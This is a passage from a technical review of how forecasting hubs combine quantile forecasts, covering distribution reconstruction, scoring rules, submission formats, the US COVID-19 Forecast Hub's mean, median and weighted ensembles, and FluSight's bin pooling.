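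The second step is to take a sample of values from each rebuilt distribution. *Ensemble Methods for Combining Hub Model Outputs* (Shandross, Howerton and Ray, 2025), the manual for hubEnsembles, gives a default of 10,000 values per team. The software spaces these evenly across the probability levels instead of drawing them at random, which reduces noise. The third step is to pool the values from all teams and compute the quantiles of the pool. With two teams, the pool has 20,000 values, and its 90% quantile is the value with 18,000 values at or below it.

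Shandross and colleagues found that normal and lognormal tails gave almost identical scores on real influenza forecasts. The ceiling described above helps explain this, since the hub scores the pool only at quantile levels the teams also reported.

### Treating reported quantiles as estimates

A spline passes through every reported quantile, so it treats each one as exact. But many teams estimate their quantiles from a limited number of simulation runs. If a team runs 100 simulations and reports the 90% quantile of the results, the true probability of a lower outcome under its model could easily be 87% or 93%. A curve through all 23 points then follows these random errors as well as the shape of the forecast.

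Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, fit a distribution that passes near the points, and use statistical theory to decide how near. Suppose a team's quantiles $\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_K$ at levels $p_1,\dots,p_K$ come from $n$ independent draws from a distribution with CDF $F$. For large $n$, the values $F(\hat q_1),\dots,F(\hat q_K)$ are approximately jointly normal, with means $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and covariances

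$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(F(\hat q_i),F(\hat q_j)\big)=\frac{\min(p_i,p_j)-p_i\,p_j}{n}$$

At the 90% level with $n=100$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}=0.03$, which gives the range of 87% to 93%. Errors at neighbouring quantiles are positively correlated, because a sample with too many high values pushes both quantiles up. The correlation between the errors at the 90% and 95% levels is about 0.69. The quantile Gaussian process uses this normal distribution as the likelihood of the reported quantiles. It puts prior distributions on the parameters of $F$, and on $n$ if the team has not stated it. Bayesian updating produces a range of plausible distributions instead of a single curve. When the shape of $F$ is unknown, Wadsworth and Niemi use a mixture of four normal distributions.

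They tested the method on simulated data against four alternatives: the spline, kernel density smoothing (which treats the quantiles as if they were raw data), an exact model of ordered samples that Nirwan and Bertschinger published in 2020, and a model that gives every quantile an independent error. In the first test, they computed 23 quantiles from samples of 50 to 5,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 3.5, with 500 repetitions for each sample size. The quantile Gaussian process and the exact model produced 90% intervals for the mean and standard deviation with coverage closer to 90% than the independent-error model did. The exact model was slightly better, but it requires a CDF that is easy to compute, which some flexible distributions lack. All three came closer to the true distribution than the spline did on most measures, but they were fitted with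 the correct assumption that the distribution was normal, which the spline did not use.

The second test was fairer. The researchers used an extreme-value distribution, a Laplace distribution and a two-humped mixture, and did not give any method the right family. The quantile Gaussian process again gave good intervals for the true quantiles, and the independent-error model's intervals were far too narrow. How it compared with the spline depended on the measure:

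- On a distance between CDFs, there was little or no difference between them.
- On total variation, which compares densities, they were similar, with the quantile Gaussian process ahead on the two-humped distribution.
- On the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of densities, the quantile Gaussian process was better for small samples and the spline for large ones.

A linear pool averages CDFs, so the first measure is the most relevant to it. Based on these simulations, a hub that only pools forecasts has little reason to replace the spline. The quantile Gaussian process is more useful to a hub that also needs densities or an estimate of how uncertain the reconstruction is.

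Wadsworth and Niemi then fitted the model to all 180,312 forecasts from the 2023–24 season of FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. The forecasts came from 39 teams and covered 53 locations, 29 dates and four horizons. They compared the WIS of the submitted quantiles with the CRPS of the rebuilt distributions. The correlation was near 0.9 at each horizon, and only five teams had a correlation below 0.85. Of the 39 teams, 16 had the same rank under both scores, and more than half moved by at most three places.

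The researchers read this as close agreement, which is fair for the field as a whole. But WIS with 23 levels already approximates the CRPS well, so a faithful reconstruction should change little, and 23 teams changed rank. Some of these changes may come from real information about the tails and some from the fitting. For example, the researchers removed any quantile equal to zero before fitting, whereas *distfromq* uses zeros to assign a probability to exactly zero cases. The theory also assumes independent draws. Similar results hold for quantile regression, which estimates each quantile directly from data, but a team that calculates its quantiles from a formula has no sampling error for the model to estimate.

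The method is slow compared with a spline. Fitting a single normal distribution to 23 quantiles usually took up to seven seconds. At that rate, a season of FluSight forecasts would take one processor about two weeks.

A hub or analyst with a record of past outcomes could also skip the reconstruction. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) uses an old data set in which one expert predicted revenue for film programmes at two cinemas, the Brattle and the Harvard Square. For each programme, the expert gave quartiles plus an "astonishingly low" and an "astonishingly high" figure, which the paper takes as the 1% and 99% quantiles. It treats the five numbers as separate point forecasts and adds the uncertainty through calibration parameters. This avoids choosing tails for the expert's distribution, but the final distribution depends on how well those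 parameters describe the expert's errors.

### Scores and weights that need more than quantiles

Missing parts of a distribution also limit how a hub can score forecasts. Team A put 40% of its probability between 100 and 140 cases. If it spread that probability evenly, the density at 120 is 0.01 per case, and its logarithmic score when 120 cases occur is $\ln 0.01=-4.6$. If it expected either about 105 or about 135 cases, the density at 120 could be close to zero and the score much lower. Team A's three quantiles are the same in both cases, so the hub can't calculate the logarithmic score from them alone.

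The CRPS needs the CDF at every value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Suppose again that 120 cases occur. The part of the integral above 140 adds almost nothing if team A's last 10% of probability sits just above 140, but it adds $0.1^2\times 860=8.6$ if that probability sits near 1,000. Team A's WIS is 10.7 in both cases. The example is extreme because it has only three levels. With the COVID-19 hub's 23 levels, Bracher and colleagues found that WIS differed visibly from the CRPS only when the outcome fell in the extreme upper tail. They warn that approximating either full-distribution score from intervals is problematic in that tail, where the outcomes matter most for hospitals.

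This affects trained ensembles because a hub normally chooses weights by optimizing a score on past forecasts. For a quantile average, the hub needs only the submitted quantiles to find the weights that would have given the lowest WIS. Statisticians usually choose the weights of a linear pool by optimizing the logarithmic score or the CRPS, so the weights depend partly on how the hub filled in the missing parts of each distribution. The logarithmic score is riskier because it uses the density. The default reconstruction in *distfromq* has a density made of flat steps, and if a forecast includes repeated values, the software returns an error because no density exists. A hub can reduce the weights' dependence on the reconstruction by rebuilding only the CDFs, pooling them, reading off the pool's quantiles at the 23 levels, and choosing the weights that minimize WIS.

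Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, show what becomes possible with full distributions. They give every possible set of weights $w$ a probability that depends on how well the resulting pool would have scored:

$$\pi(w\mid\text{data})\propto\exp\{-\eta\,T\,S_T(w)\}\,\pi(w)$$

Here $S_T(w)$ is a weighted average of the pool's scores over $T$ past weeks. Each week counts 98% as much as the one after it, so a forecast from ten weeks earlier has about 82% of the latest one's influence. The constant $\eta$ sets how much the data count relative to the prior $\pi(w)$, which can pull the weights towards equality. This is useful because equal weights often perform better than fitted ones, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. On the 2023–24 influenza forecasts, the method did better than both equal weights and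 Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its estimated probability of being the true one, and can give all the weight to a single model once there is enough data.

### What each submission format allows

A hub could avoid reconstruction by asking teams for something other than quantiles. Wu and Griffin note that how forecasts can be combined depends on their format. The table below follows a 2023 comparison of five formats by Wadsworth and colleagues, with some details from the hub software.

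| Format | Numbers per forecast | Logarithmic score | CRPS | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 262 for 131 bins | Yes | Yes | Yes, limited by bin width | Yes |
| Samples | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Only after estimating a density | Yes | Yes | Yes, by merging the draws |
| Standard (parametric) distribution | 3 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantiles | 46 for 23 levels | No | Approximated by WIS | Yes | Only after reconstruction |
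| Mixture of standard distributions | About 4 per component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single standard distribution is the most compact format, but it forces every forecast into a standard shape, and a team that simulates epidemics may have no formula for its forecast. Bins allow any shape within their limits, but someone must be able to set a sensible range in advance. Samples suit simulation models best, and they are the only one of the five formats that hubs already use to record trajectories, which are whole paths over several weeks.

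Storage is the main argument against samples, and it has become weaker. The COVID-19 hub's whole repository took up 11.7 gigabytes in April 2022, which would fit on a phone. Replacing the 23 quantiles with 100 draws would bring the total to roughly 50 gigabytes. With 10,000 draws it would be about 5 terabytes, a burden for a public repository that anyone should be able to download. But 100 draws are too few to estimate a 99% quantile reliably, since only about one of them lies above it. A hub that needs accurate tails therefore has to ask for many more draws or accept noisy tail estimates.

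### The proposal to collect mixtures

Wadsworth and colleagues argue for the format in the last row of the table, in which each team would submit a short list of standard distributions with weights. In one of their examples, one team submits a lognormal distribution with parameters 2 and 1 and weight 0.3, and a normal distribution with mean 2.1, standard deviation 1 and weight 0.7. A second team submits a normal with mean 1.5, standard deviation 1 and weight 0.4, and a normal with mean 4, standard deviation 2 and weight 0.6.

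An equally weighted linear pool of the two forecasts is then exact and takes almost no computation. The hub lists all four components and halves their weights, to 0.15, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.3. It can also use either full-distribution score, though the two scores can rank the forecasts differently. If the outcome is 3, the first forecast is better on the logarithmic score, with a penalty of 1.55 against 1.85, while the second is better on the CRPS, at 0.53 against 0.63. Storing mixtures need not make the files larger. A forecast with 23 quantiles fills 138 cells in a COVID-19 hub spreadsheet, including labels such as the location and target, and a mixture with 17 components would fill 136.

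To test whether mixtures could represent teams' forecasts, the researchers fitted one to five normal components to old submissions. For influenza, they sampled 1,141 binned forecasts and successfully fitted 1,103. They then compared the probabilities that the original and fitted forecasts gave to the correct bin. The correlation between these probabilities rose from 0.58 with one component to 0.89 with five. For COVID-19, they used 2,319 quantile forecasts of national deaths and compared WIS before and after fitting. The correlation between these scores was above 0.999 even with a single normal distribution.

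The COVID-19 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that one normal distribution is enough. The sample mixed weekly and cumulative deaths, whose scores differ greatly in size, and this probably inflated the correlation. WIS is also not very sensitive to a distribution's shape. The influenza result is a more demanding test because it is based on the probability given to the actual outcome, which the logarithmic score uses. Fits with five components still left noticeable differences on that test. More components might remove them, as might letting each component have its own standard deviation, which the proposed format allows but these fits did not.

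Teams would have to do much of the work. A team whose model already produces a formula could submit it directly, but a team that runs simulations or estimates quantiles with machine learning would have to fit a mixture to its output every week for every location and horizon. The failed fits suggest that this would sometimes go wrong. Wadsworth and colleagues acknowledge that some models may not suit the format, that hubs may not want to change established systems, and that teams would need better tools. They also say that finding unequal weights for a pool of mixtures could take a lot of computing, and that forecasting several weeks or places jointly needs further research.

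Some teams would still have to guess at the tails if they submitted mixtures. A team that estimates 23 quantiles directly knows no more than the hub about what lies beyond the 99% level, so it would choose a tail only because the format requires one. For most models, though, the team is better placed than the hub to make that choice, and it would be scored on it. That is an advantage for a hub that wants to use linear pools or the logarithmic score. A hub that plans to take the mean or median of the quantiles would gain very little, and would have to ask dozens of teams to rewrite their code.

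The hub data standard that Shandross and colleagues described in January 2026 accepts probabilistic forecasts as quantiles, samples, bin or category probabilities, or cumulative probabilities at fixed values, but so far has no type for mixtures. A hub that wants a linear pool can collect cumulative probabilities or samples and pool them directly, though hubEnsembles can only give samples equal weights. To build a linear pool from years of existing quantile forecasts, a hub needs the spline and an assumed tail.

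## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: from mean to median to trained weights

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to choose a format within weeks, for a disease with no past seasons to learn from. It asked for quantiles because bins, the format of earlier challenges, were impractical when nobody knew how large the outcomes would be. It began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases that July. The US death toll was 169,481 in mid-August, when Taylor and Taylor (2020) made an early study of the hub's data in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, and 439,530 by the end of January 2021. One set of bins would have had to cover that growth and also work for small states such as Vermont.

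The format narrowed the hub's later options. All the rules that Ray and colleagues tested for it combine the teams' values one quantile level at a time, and none of them is a linear pool. At first the hub took the mean at each level. It switched to the median in July 2020. In November 2021 it began to give better-scoring teams more weight in its forecasts of deaths, and in January 2022 it put a limit on those weights. (Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, date the change to weights to the last week of September 2021.)

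### One faulty forecast among five

The hub stopped using the mean because teams sometimes submitted forecasts that were wildly wrong. Ray and colleagues attribute these errors to software errors, incorrect assumptions and models that handled unusual data badly. In Ohio, for example, the data available on 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths, and a week later the data providers had spread those deaths over earlier weeks. Teams' forecasts from the uncorrected data differed by several orders of magnitude.

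Suppose five teams forecast next week's deaths in a state, and a bug multiplies all of team E's values by ten.

| | Level 0.05 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Team B | 90 | 110 | 140 |
| Team C | 85 | 105 | 150 |
| Team D | 70 | 95 | 125 |
| Team E, as intended | 95 | 120 | 160 |
| Team E, as submitted | 950 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Quantile mean without the bug | 84 | 106 | 141 |
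| Quantile mean with the bug | 255 | 322 | 429 |
| Quantile median, with or without the bug | 85 | 105 | 140 |

The bug triples the mean and moves its 90% interval to 255–429 deaths, a range that no team considered likely. The median doesn't change, because team E's values were already the highest in each column. If the bug had hit team D, whose values were the lowest, the median would have moved up one place in each column, to 90, 110 and 150.

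If 108 people die, the median's WIS over these three levels is 2.8. The mean scores 2.6 without the bug and 175 with it. The mean is slightly better in an ordinary week here, but it would take more than 600 such weeks to make up for one faulty submission. Ray and colleagues found that in the real forecasts, too, the equally weighted mean and median had similar scores most of the time, but the mean occasionally failed badly, usually when one team had submitted an extreme forecast.

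The hub could have removed faulty submissions and kept the mean. Until late July 2020 it screened forecasts partly by eye, comparing them with the recorded number of deaths. But an extreme forecast may be right. At the start of new waves of cases, at most two teams correctly predicted exponential growth, and their forecasts looked much like earlier predictions of growth that never came. A filter strict enough to remove those false alarms could also have removed the few successful forecasts of the Omicron wave.

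The median doesn't solve this problem either. If four teams expect about 100 deaths and one correctly expects 1,000, the median stays near 100. Using the median protected the hub's ensemble from faulty forecasts, but it also kept the ensemble from following one or two teams that correctly predicted a surge.

### Properties of the quantile median

Taking a separate median at each level can't cause quantile crossing, even though different teams can supply the middle value at different levels. In the table, for example, team C supplies the ensemble's two lower values and team B the highest. Suppose the number of teams is odd and the ensemble's value at level 0.9 is 200. More than half of the teams then reported at least 200 at that level. Because the hub rejected submissions with quantiles out of order, those teams also reported at least 200 at level 0.95, so the median at that level is at least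 200 too. With an even number of teams, the same reasoning applies to each of the two middle values.

This argument holds only if every quantile level uses the same teams with the same weights. The hub kept the teams the same by including only forecasts with a complete set of quantiles. The quantile mean is also safe under these conditions, but neither rule is safe if a hub fits separate weights for each quantile level.

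The median also makes the choice between horizontal and vertical combination much less important. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, proposed taking the median of experts' probabilities at each value (vertical combination). They showed that under certain conditions, mainly that the number of forecasts is odd, this is equivalent to taking the median of the experts' quantiles (horizontal combination). *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that with an odd number of forecasts, the combined curve is the same at any angle.

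To see why, suppose there are five teams. The median probability of at most 150 deaths is 0.9 or more exactly when at least three teams put that probability at 0.9 or more. A team does so exactly when its 0.9 quantile is 150 or less. If at least three teams have a 0.9 quantile of 150 or less, so does the median, and otherwise it does not. The same reasoning applies to every value and every level, so taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the quantiles.

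With an even number of teams, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the result again depends on whether one averages probabilities or quantiles. With only two teams, the median is the mean. For the two normal forecasts with means of 100 and 120 cases, the quantile median gives a 50% chance of at most 110 cases, while the median of the probabilities (the vertical median) gives 43%. With twenty or thirty teams, the two middle curves usually lie close together, so the difference is small. A hub that collects quantiles from that many teams can therefore calculate the vertical median, at least very nearly, without reconstructing any team's CDF.

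Like the linear pool, the median of calibrated forecasts is too wide, although *Angular Combining* notes that it is less miscalibrated than the pool. If three calibrated teams have independent PIT values, the PIT variance is 0.050 for their median and 0.028 for their linear pool. A calibrated forecast has a PIT variance of 0.083, so the median's shortfall is about 40% smaller than the pool's. Independence is an extreme case, because real teams share data and make similar errors.

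There is little theory beyond this. *Learning to forecast* (2022), by the organisers of a forecasting challenge for students, says they knew of no theoretical results on the median of quantile forecasts. They used the median alongside the mean because the median is more robust to outliers. The hub's case for the median was also mostly practical.

### Weighting teams by their recent scores

An equal-weight median gives a team with an excellent record the same weight as a team that scores worse than the baseline every week. Ray and colleagues tested whether weighting teams by their past scores would improve the forecasts. From late July 2020 to the end of April 2021, they tried many methods alongside the hub's weekly releases. To avoid the advantage of hindsight, they fixed four of these on 3 May 2021 and followed them, unchanged, until 14 March 2022: the equally weighted mean and median, and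 a weighted version of each. The forecasts covered weekly cases and deaths in US states and territories, one to four weeks ahead.

Each week's weights depended only on data that the hub had at the time. Reported counts sometimes changed substantially after publication, and a team that looked good against the first figures could look poor against the revised ones. An ensemble trained on revised data would have used information that no forecaster had at the time. For the final evaluation, the researchers scored all forecasts against the counts as they stood on 16 May 2022.

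The weights come from each team's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. If $r_m$ is that score for team $m$, its weight is

$$w_m=\frac{\exp(-\theta\,r_m)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta\,r_j)}$$

$\theta$ controls how strongly the ensemble favours teams with better scores. When $\theta=0$, all teams have equal weight. Each week the researchers tried a range of values and kept the one that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the training window. For three teams with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, $\theta=1$ gives weights of 40%, 33% and 27%, while $\theta=5$ gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Only $\theta$ has to be estimated, however many teams there are, which helps when the record is short.

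In the weighted mean, these weights multiply the teams' values. The weighted median sorts the values at each level and takes the first one at which the cumulative weight reaches half of the total. If a single team holds 67% of the weight, the weighted median is close to that team's own forecast at every level, differing only because the hub's software interpolates between neighbouring values. Weighting can therefore undo the median's protection against an extreme forecast if it comes from the team with the most weight, though the weighted median still resists one from a team with little weight.

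The method also requires choosing a training window and how many of the best-scoring teams to keep. During development, Ray and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history, along with different numbers of teams. Windows of 8 to 12 weeks looked slightly better, but not conclusively, and the number of teams hardly affected the weighted median. The researchers chose 12 weeks and the top ten teams as reasonable middle values.

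More flexible weighting schemes did little to improve scores. Fitting each team's weight directly, by minimizing the ensemble's past WIS, could do about as well, but the results depended more on the training window and the number of teams. Separate weights for each forecast horizon gave small gains one and two weeks ahead and slightly worse scores at three and four weeks. This may be partly because long-range forecasts take longer to score. With a four-week window, only one week's four-week-ahead forecasts have outcomes by the time the hub needs the weights. Separate weights for each quantile level made the scores worse.

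### Better for deaths, worse for cases

In the development period, the weighted methods beat the unweighted ones for both cases and deaths. In the following period, they still did better for deaths but did worse for cases.

For deaths, the weighted median beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week and was always among the best forecasts in the hub. For cases, it did worse than the equally weighted median, with an average WIS about 2,387 higher. The weighted mean's was about 2,005 higher, so taking a median instead of a mean gave no protection here.

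The difference comes from how consistently the teams performed. Two models of deaths, Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, kept doing well, so a good score over the past 12 weeks predicted good forecasts in the next four. Deaths are also easier to forecast because cases rise first. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the best death models generally used reported cases as an input. Nobody had an equally good early signal for cases.

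For many months, the case forecasts also had a reliable top performer, a model called LNQ-ens1, and the weighted ensemble did well by giving it a large weight. LNQ-ens1 stopped contributing in June 2021, and much of its weight passed to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. But it kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which was one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron but then forecast too many cases near the peak.

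A model that predicts growth scores best while cases are rising, but those scores are only available afterwards. A method that weights models by past scores therefore gives this model more weight just as the wave is about to turn. The researchers checked this pattern at 159 local peaks in state case counts. In forecasts made the week before a peak, the trained methods were better than the equally weighted median for the peak week itself, but they had much larger errors for the weeks after it. For deaths, training did not make the forecasts overshoot more.

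Ray and colleagues also calculated, with hindsight, the weights that would have been best each week. These changed so much that one week's best weights would have been a poor guide to the next week's. The trained ensembles came closer to this ideal for deaths than for cases. The remaining gap shows that better weights exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. The researchers think the most promising approach is to let the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases, so that training could identify which models are more reliable in a rising phase and which near a peak. That would require records covering several waves.

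### A limit on any one team's weight

After seeing that the case ensemble had relied heavily on single models, the researchers tested limits on the largest weight in January 2022, using past forecasts. The limits ranged from 10% to no limit. They applied each one by excluding values of $\theta$ that gave any team more weight than the limit. With ten teams, a 10% limit forces equal weights.

For cases, the limit improved the average WIS considerably and worked best at 20% to 30%. The gains came mostly in short periods near the peaks of waves. For deaths, any limit of about 30% or more made little difference, because the ensemble had rarely given one model that much weight. A limit of 10% was unhelpful for both. Tighter limits also slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals.

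The hub limited each team's weight to 30%. The test of this limit was much weaker than the one that began in May 2021, because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent, and they warn readers to treat the result with caution. But the hub's official weighted ensemble was for deaths, where the limit barely worsened WIS. The limit also keeps any one team from dominating the ensemble, which guards against the kind of failure that had occurred with cases.

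### Intervals that were too narrow

None of these changes fixed the calibration of the case forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made over 73 weeks. The hub's ensemble beat the baseline on relative WIS at the national, state and county levels, and was one of only two models that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory in the analysis. But in November 2020, as the winter wave began, its one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in fewer than half of the states and territories. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because of these repeated failures.

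An ensemble can have a good relative WIS and poor coverage if the teams it combines are overconfident. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Combining forecasts level by level can't correct overconfidence shared by most teams, because the resulting interval is about as wide as a typical team's. Ray and colleagues confirmed that the ensemble's 95% interval usually ranked near the middle of the teams' intervals in width.

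Using the mean did not fix the ensemble's calibration. For cases, median-based ensembles gave lower forecasts overall than mean-based ones, which worsened their calibration because the forecasts already tended to be too low. Forecasts of deaths were better centred but too narrow, and neither type of ensemble was consistently better calibrated. Weighting improved calibration during development. In the later test, the weighted median covered the upper tail better and the lower tail slightly worse.

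A linear pool would have been wider when teams disagreed about where a wave was heading, and the expert panels suggest that the extra width helps most when forecasters are overconfident. But a pool is vulnerable to faulty submissions. In the five-team example, team E's forecast supplies a fifth of the pool's probability, so the bug would push the pool's 0.95 quantile above 1,200 deaths. Ray and colleagues mention the pool as a possible next step but say it would probably need a way to screen out extreme forecasts. Such screening would again have to distinguish a bug from a correct warning.

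### Taylor and Taylor's studies of the same hub

Kathryn and James Taylor compared combination rules on the hub's death forecasts three times as the data accumulated, and the ranking of the mean and the median changed each time. In their August 2020 study, which used data from the first months, the mean did well where deaths were high, and the median and some trimmed means did better elsewhere. A trimmed mean drops a share of the highest and lowest values at each level and averages the rest, and the median is the extreme case. In Taylor and Taylor (2023), *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, which covers the 40 weeks to January 2021, the median was very useful in the early weeks, but the mean was preferable after that. Weighting teams in inverse proportion to their past scores gave the best results overall.

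Their 2022 study, the longest, covers up to 88 weeks of forecasts from 60 models for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the whole country. It analyzes weekly and cumulative deaths separately. The table shows how much better or worse each rule's WIS was than the mean's in the first and second halves of the test period.

| | Weekly deaths, first half | Weekly deaths, second half | Cumulative deaths, first half | Cumulative deaths, second half |
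|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +8.3% | +2.2% | +8.9% | +65.7% |
| Trimmed mean | +4.1% | +2.8% | +8.4% | +60.4% |
| Inverse-score weights | +4.1% | +2.7% | +7.6% | +33.9% |
| Best single model so far | −13.4% | −30.1% | −9.5% | +38.8% |

Over the whole period, the median was about 7% better than the mean for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths. The cumulative figure is so large because the mean did so poorly. In the second half of the period, even picking the model with the best record beat the mean by 39% for cumulative deaths, although that rule lost to the mean in every other comparison. Taylor and Taylor attribute the mean's poor performance to outlying forecasts, which also hurt inverse-score weighting because it produces a weighted mean. Inverse-score weighting was competitive for weekly deaths, where outliers did less harm. On the 95% interval alone, it was about 12%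 better than the mean, compared with 8% for the median.

These results support the hub's decision to use the median. The median's advantage was small in most periods and huge when something went wrong, as in the five-team example, so the results don't show that it is 43% better in general. A study of a quiet period can easily find that the mean is better, as the one on the first 40 weeks did. In the longest study, the mean was still slightly ahead of the median for the national total of weekly deaths.

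The choice of teams also mattered. When Taylor and Taylor combined only compartmental models, which simulate how people move between stages such as susceptible, infected and recovered, the mean improved by 5% for weekly deaths and by 40% for cumulative deaths. The median was better with all the models included. A hub that uses the mean therefore has to choose teams more carefully than one that uses the median. The median suited the Forecast Hub, which accepted forecasts from anyone who met its format rules.

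Both groups found that weights can improve forecasts of deaths, but Taylor and Taylor's evidence for this is weaker. They scored past forecasts against the counts published on 15 January 2022, so their weights could reflect revisions made after the forecasts. They also show that there was little to gain from finding the best team, since none of the 27 models that forecast weekly deaths often enough to compare had a better overall WIS than either the mean or the median.

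### Weights for every proper score at once

These weights are all designed to achieve a low WIS or interval score, but a team can score well and still be a poor guide for a particular decision. Take again the hospital for which running short costs twenty times as much as preparing, and suppose it has 120 beds. It only needs to know whether the forecast's 0.95 quantile is above 120. The relative penalties are 0.05 for an unnecessary expansion and 0.95 for a missed one. The pinball loss adds up these penalties over all possible thresholds with equal weight, while other proper scores for quantiles give some thresholds more weight.

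Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, look for an ensemble that does well on all such scores at once. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every combination of threshold, quantile level and team. The weight grows when the algorithm's own forecasts have done worse than that team's for that threshold and level. Each week the algorithm chooses the quantiles that minimize the weighted shortfall under the worst possible outcome. It chooses all levels jointly to keep the quantiles in order, because solving for each level separately could produce crossings, and sorting the values afterwards could raise the loss. The forecast may involve a random choice, but only between two nearby values at each level.

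The guarantee compares the algorithm with the best single team, which may be a different team for each score. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. After $T$ weeks with $B$ teams, $N$ quantile levels and $m$ possible values for the outcome, the algorithm's average loss exceeds the best team's by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log(mNB)}{T}}$$

when the learning rate, which sets how fast the weights change, has its theoretically best value. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't assume that good teams stay good. It also shrinks with time at about the same rate as the usual bounds for a single score, which is the main theoretical advance.

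For a hub, though, the bound is too loose to be useful, so the case for using the method has to rest on how it performs in practice. With 18 teams, 23 levels, 500 possible values and 127 weeks, the bound is 1.24, but scores lie between 0 and 1 and so can never differ by more than 1 anyway. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take nearly 20,000 weeks. If the hub's results for deaths are typical, the best single team is also easy to beat, because the plain median was already better than every regular team there.

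Kim and colleagues tested it on the hub's forecasts of weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions from December 2020 to June 2023, using those 18 teams, 23 quantile levels and 127 weeks. For the national series, it beat the hub's ensemble at all four horizons, both on its worst shortfall across thresholds and on the sum of pinball losses, which gives the same ranking as WIS. The advantage grew with the horizon. Results across the states were similar.

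This test was retrospective, and its main results use the learning rate that turned out best for each measure, whereas the hub issued its ensemble each week without hindsight. Kim and colleagues partly address this advantage by also running the national series with the learning rate fixed at the value theory recommends. The algorithm still did at least as well as the hub's ensemble at every horizon, and its results were not very sensitive to the learning rate.

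It is less clear whether the improvement came from aiming at every score. A much simpler method, which learns separate weights for each quantile level from past pinball losses, did about as well on the national series. Across the states, the new algorithm was slightly better on its own measure and clearly better on pinball loss, especially three and four weeks ahead. Some of the improvement over the hub may therefore come just from learning weights. If so, training worked better for hospital admissions than it did for the hub's case forecasts, but trained weights also looked good for cases until Ray and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and waited for new data.

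## CDC's FluSight: from probability bins to quantiles

FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little influenza to forecast. Teams first submitted probabilities for bins, and since 2021–22 they have submitted quantiles. The COVID-19 hub, by contrast, asked for quantiles from the start, so its record can't be used to measure how much the format affects an ensemble.

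### Pooling bin by bin

In the 2010s, teams forecast influenza-like illness, which the CDC tracks as a percentage of doctor visits. They predicted its level one to four weeks ahead, when the season would start, and when and how high it would peak. A forecast of the level could have 131 bins between 0% and 13%, according to Wadsworth and colleagues.

Every team used the same bins, so anyone could build a linear pool by averaging the teams' probabilities for each bin. If one team gave the bin from 3.0% to 3.1% a 10% chance and another gave it 4%, the equally weighted pool gave it 7%. This method doesn't require reconstructing each team's CDF or making assumptions about its tails.

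Bins also allowed logarithmic scoring. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, evaluate these early seasons with the exponentiated logarithmic score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities a team gave to the actual outcomes. Suppose team A gave the correct bin a probability of 0.40 in one week and 0.02 in the next, and team B gave it 0.05 and 0.30. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.12 (higher is better). Pooling the forecasts by averaging their probabilities gives 0.225 and 0.16, for a score of 0.19, which is better than either team's. A pool's logarithmic score is never worse than the average of its components' logarithmic scores, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but it can be worse than the best component's score.

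Weights for such a pool are also easy to find. The FluSight Network, a group of teams, compared equal weights with weights from the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. For each past week, the algorithm calculates each team's share of the probability the pool gave the correct bin, then makes the team's average share its new weight. In the example, starting from equal weights, team A supplied 89% of that probability in the first week and 6% in the second, so its weight falls from 50% to 48%. Repeating the step until the weight stops changing brings it to 46%, which gives the pool its best logarithmic score on those two weeks.

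Nicholas Reich, one of the network's organisers, told Contagion in *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* that the weighted pool was more accurate overall than any individual model. But simple pools of short-range forecasts tend to be too wide, and Shandross and colleagues mention two proposed remedies, the beta transformation and weights that change over time.

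### A new target and a new score

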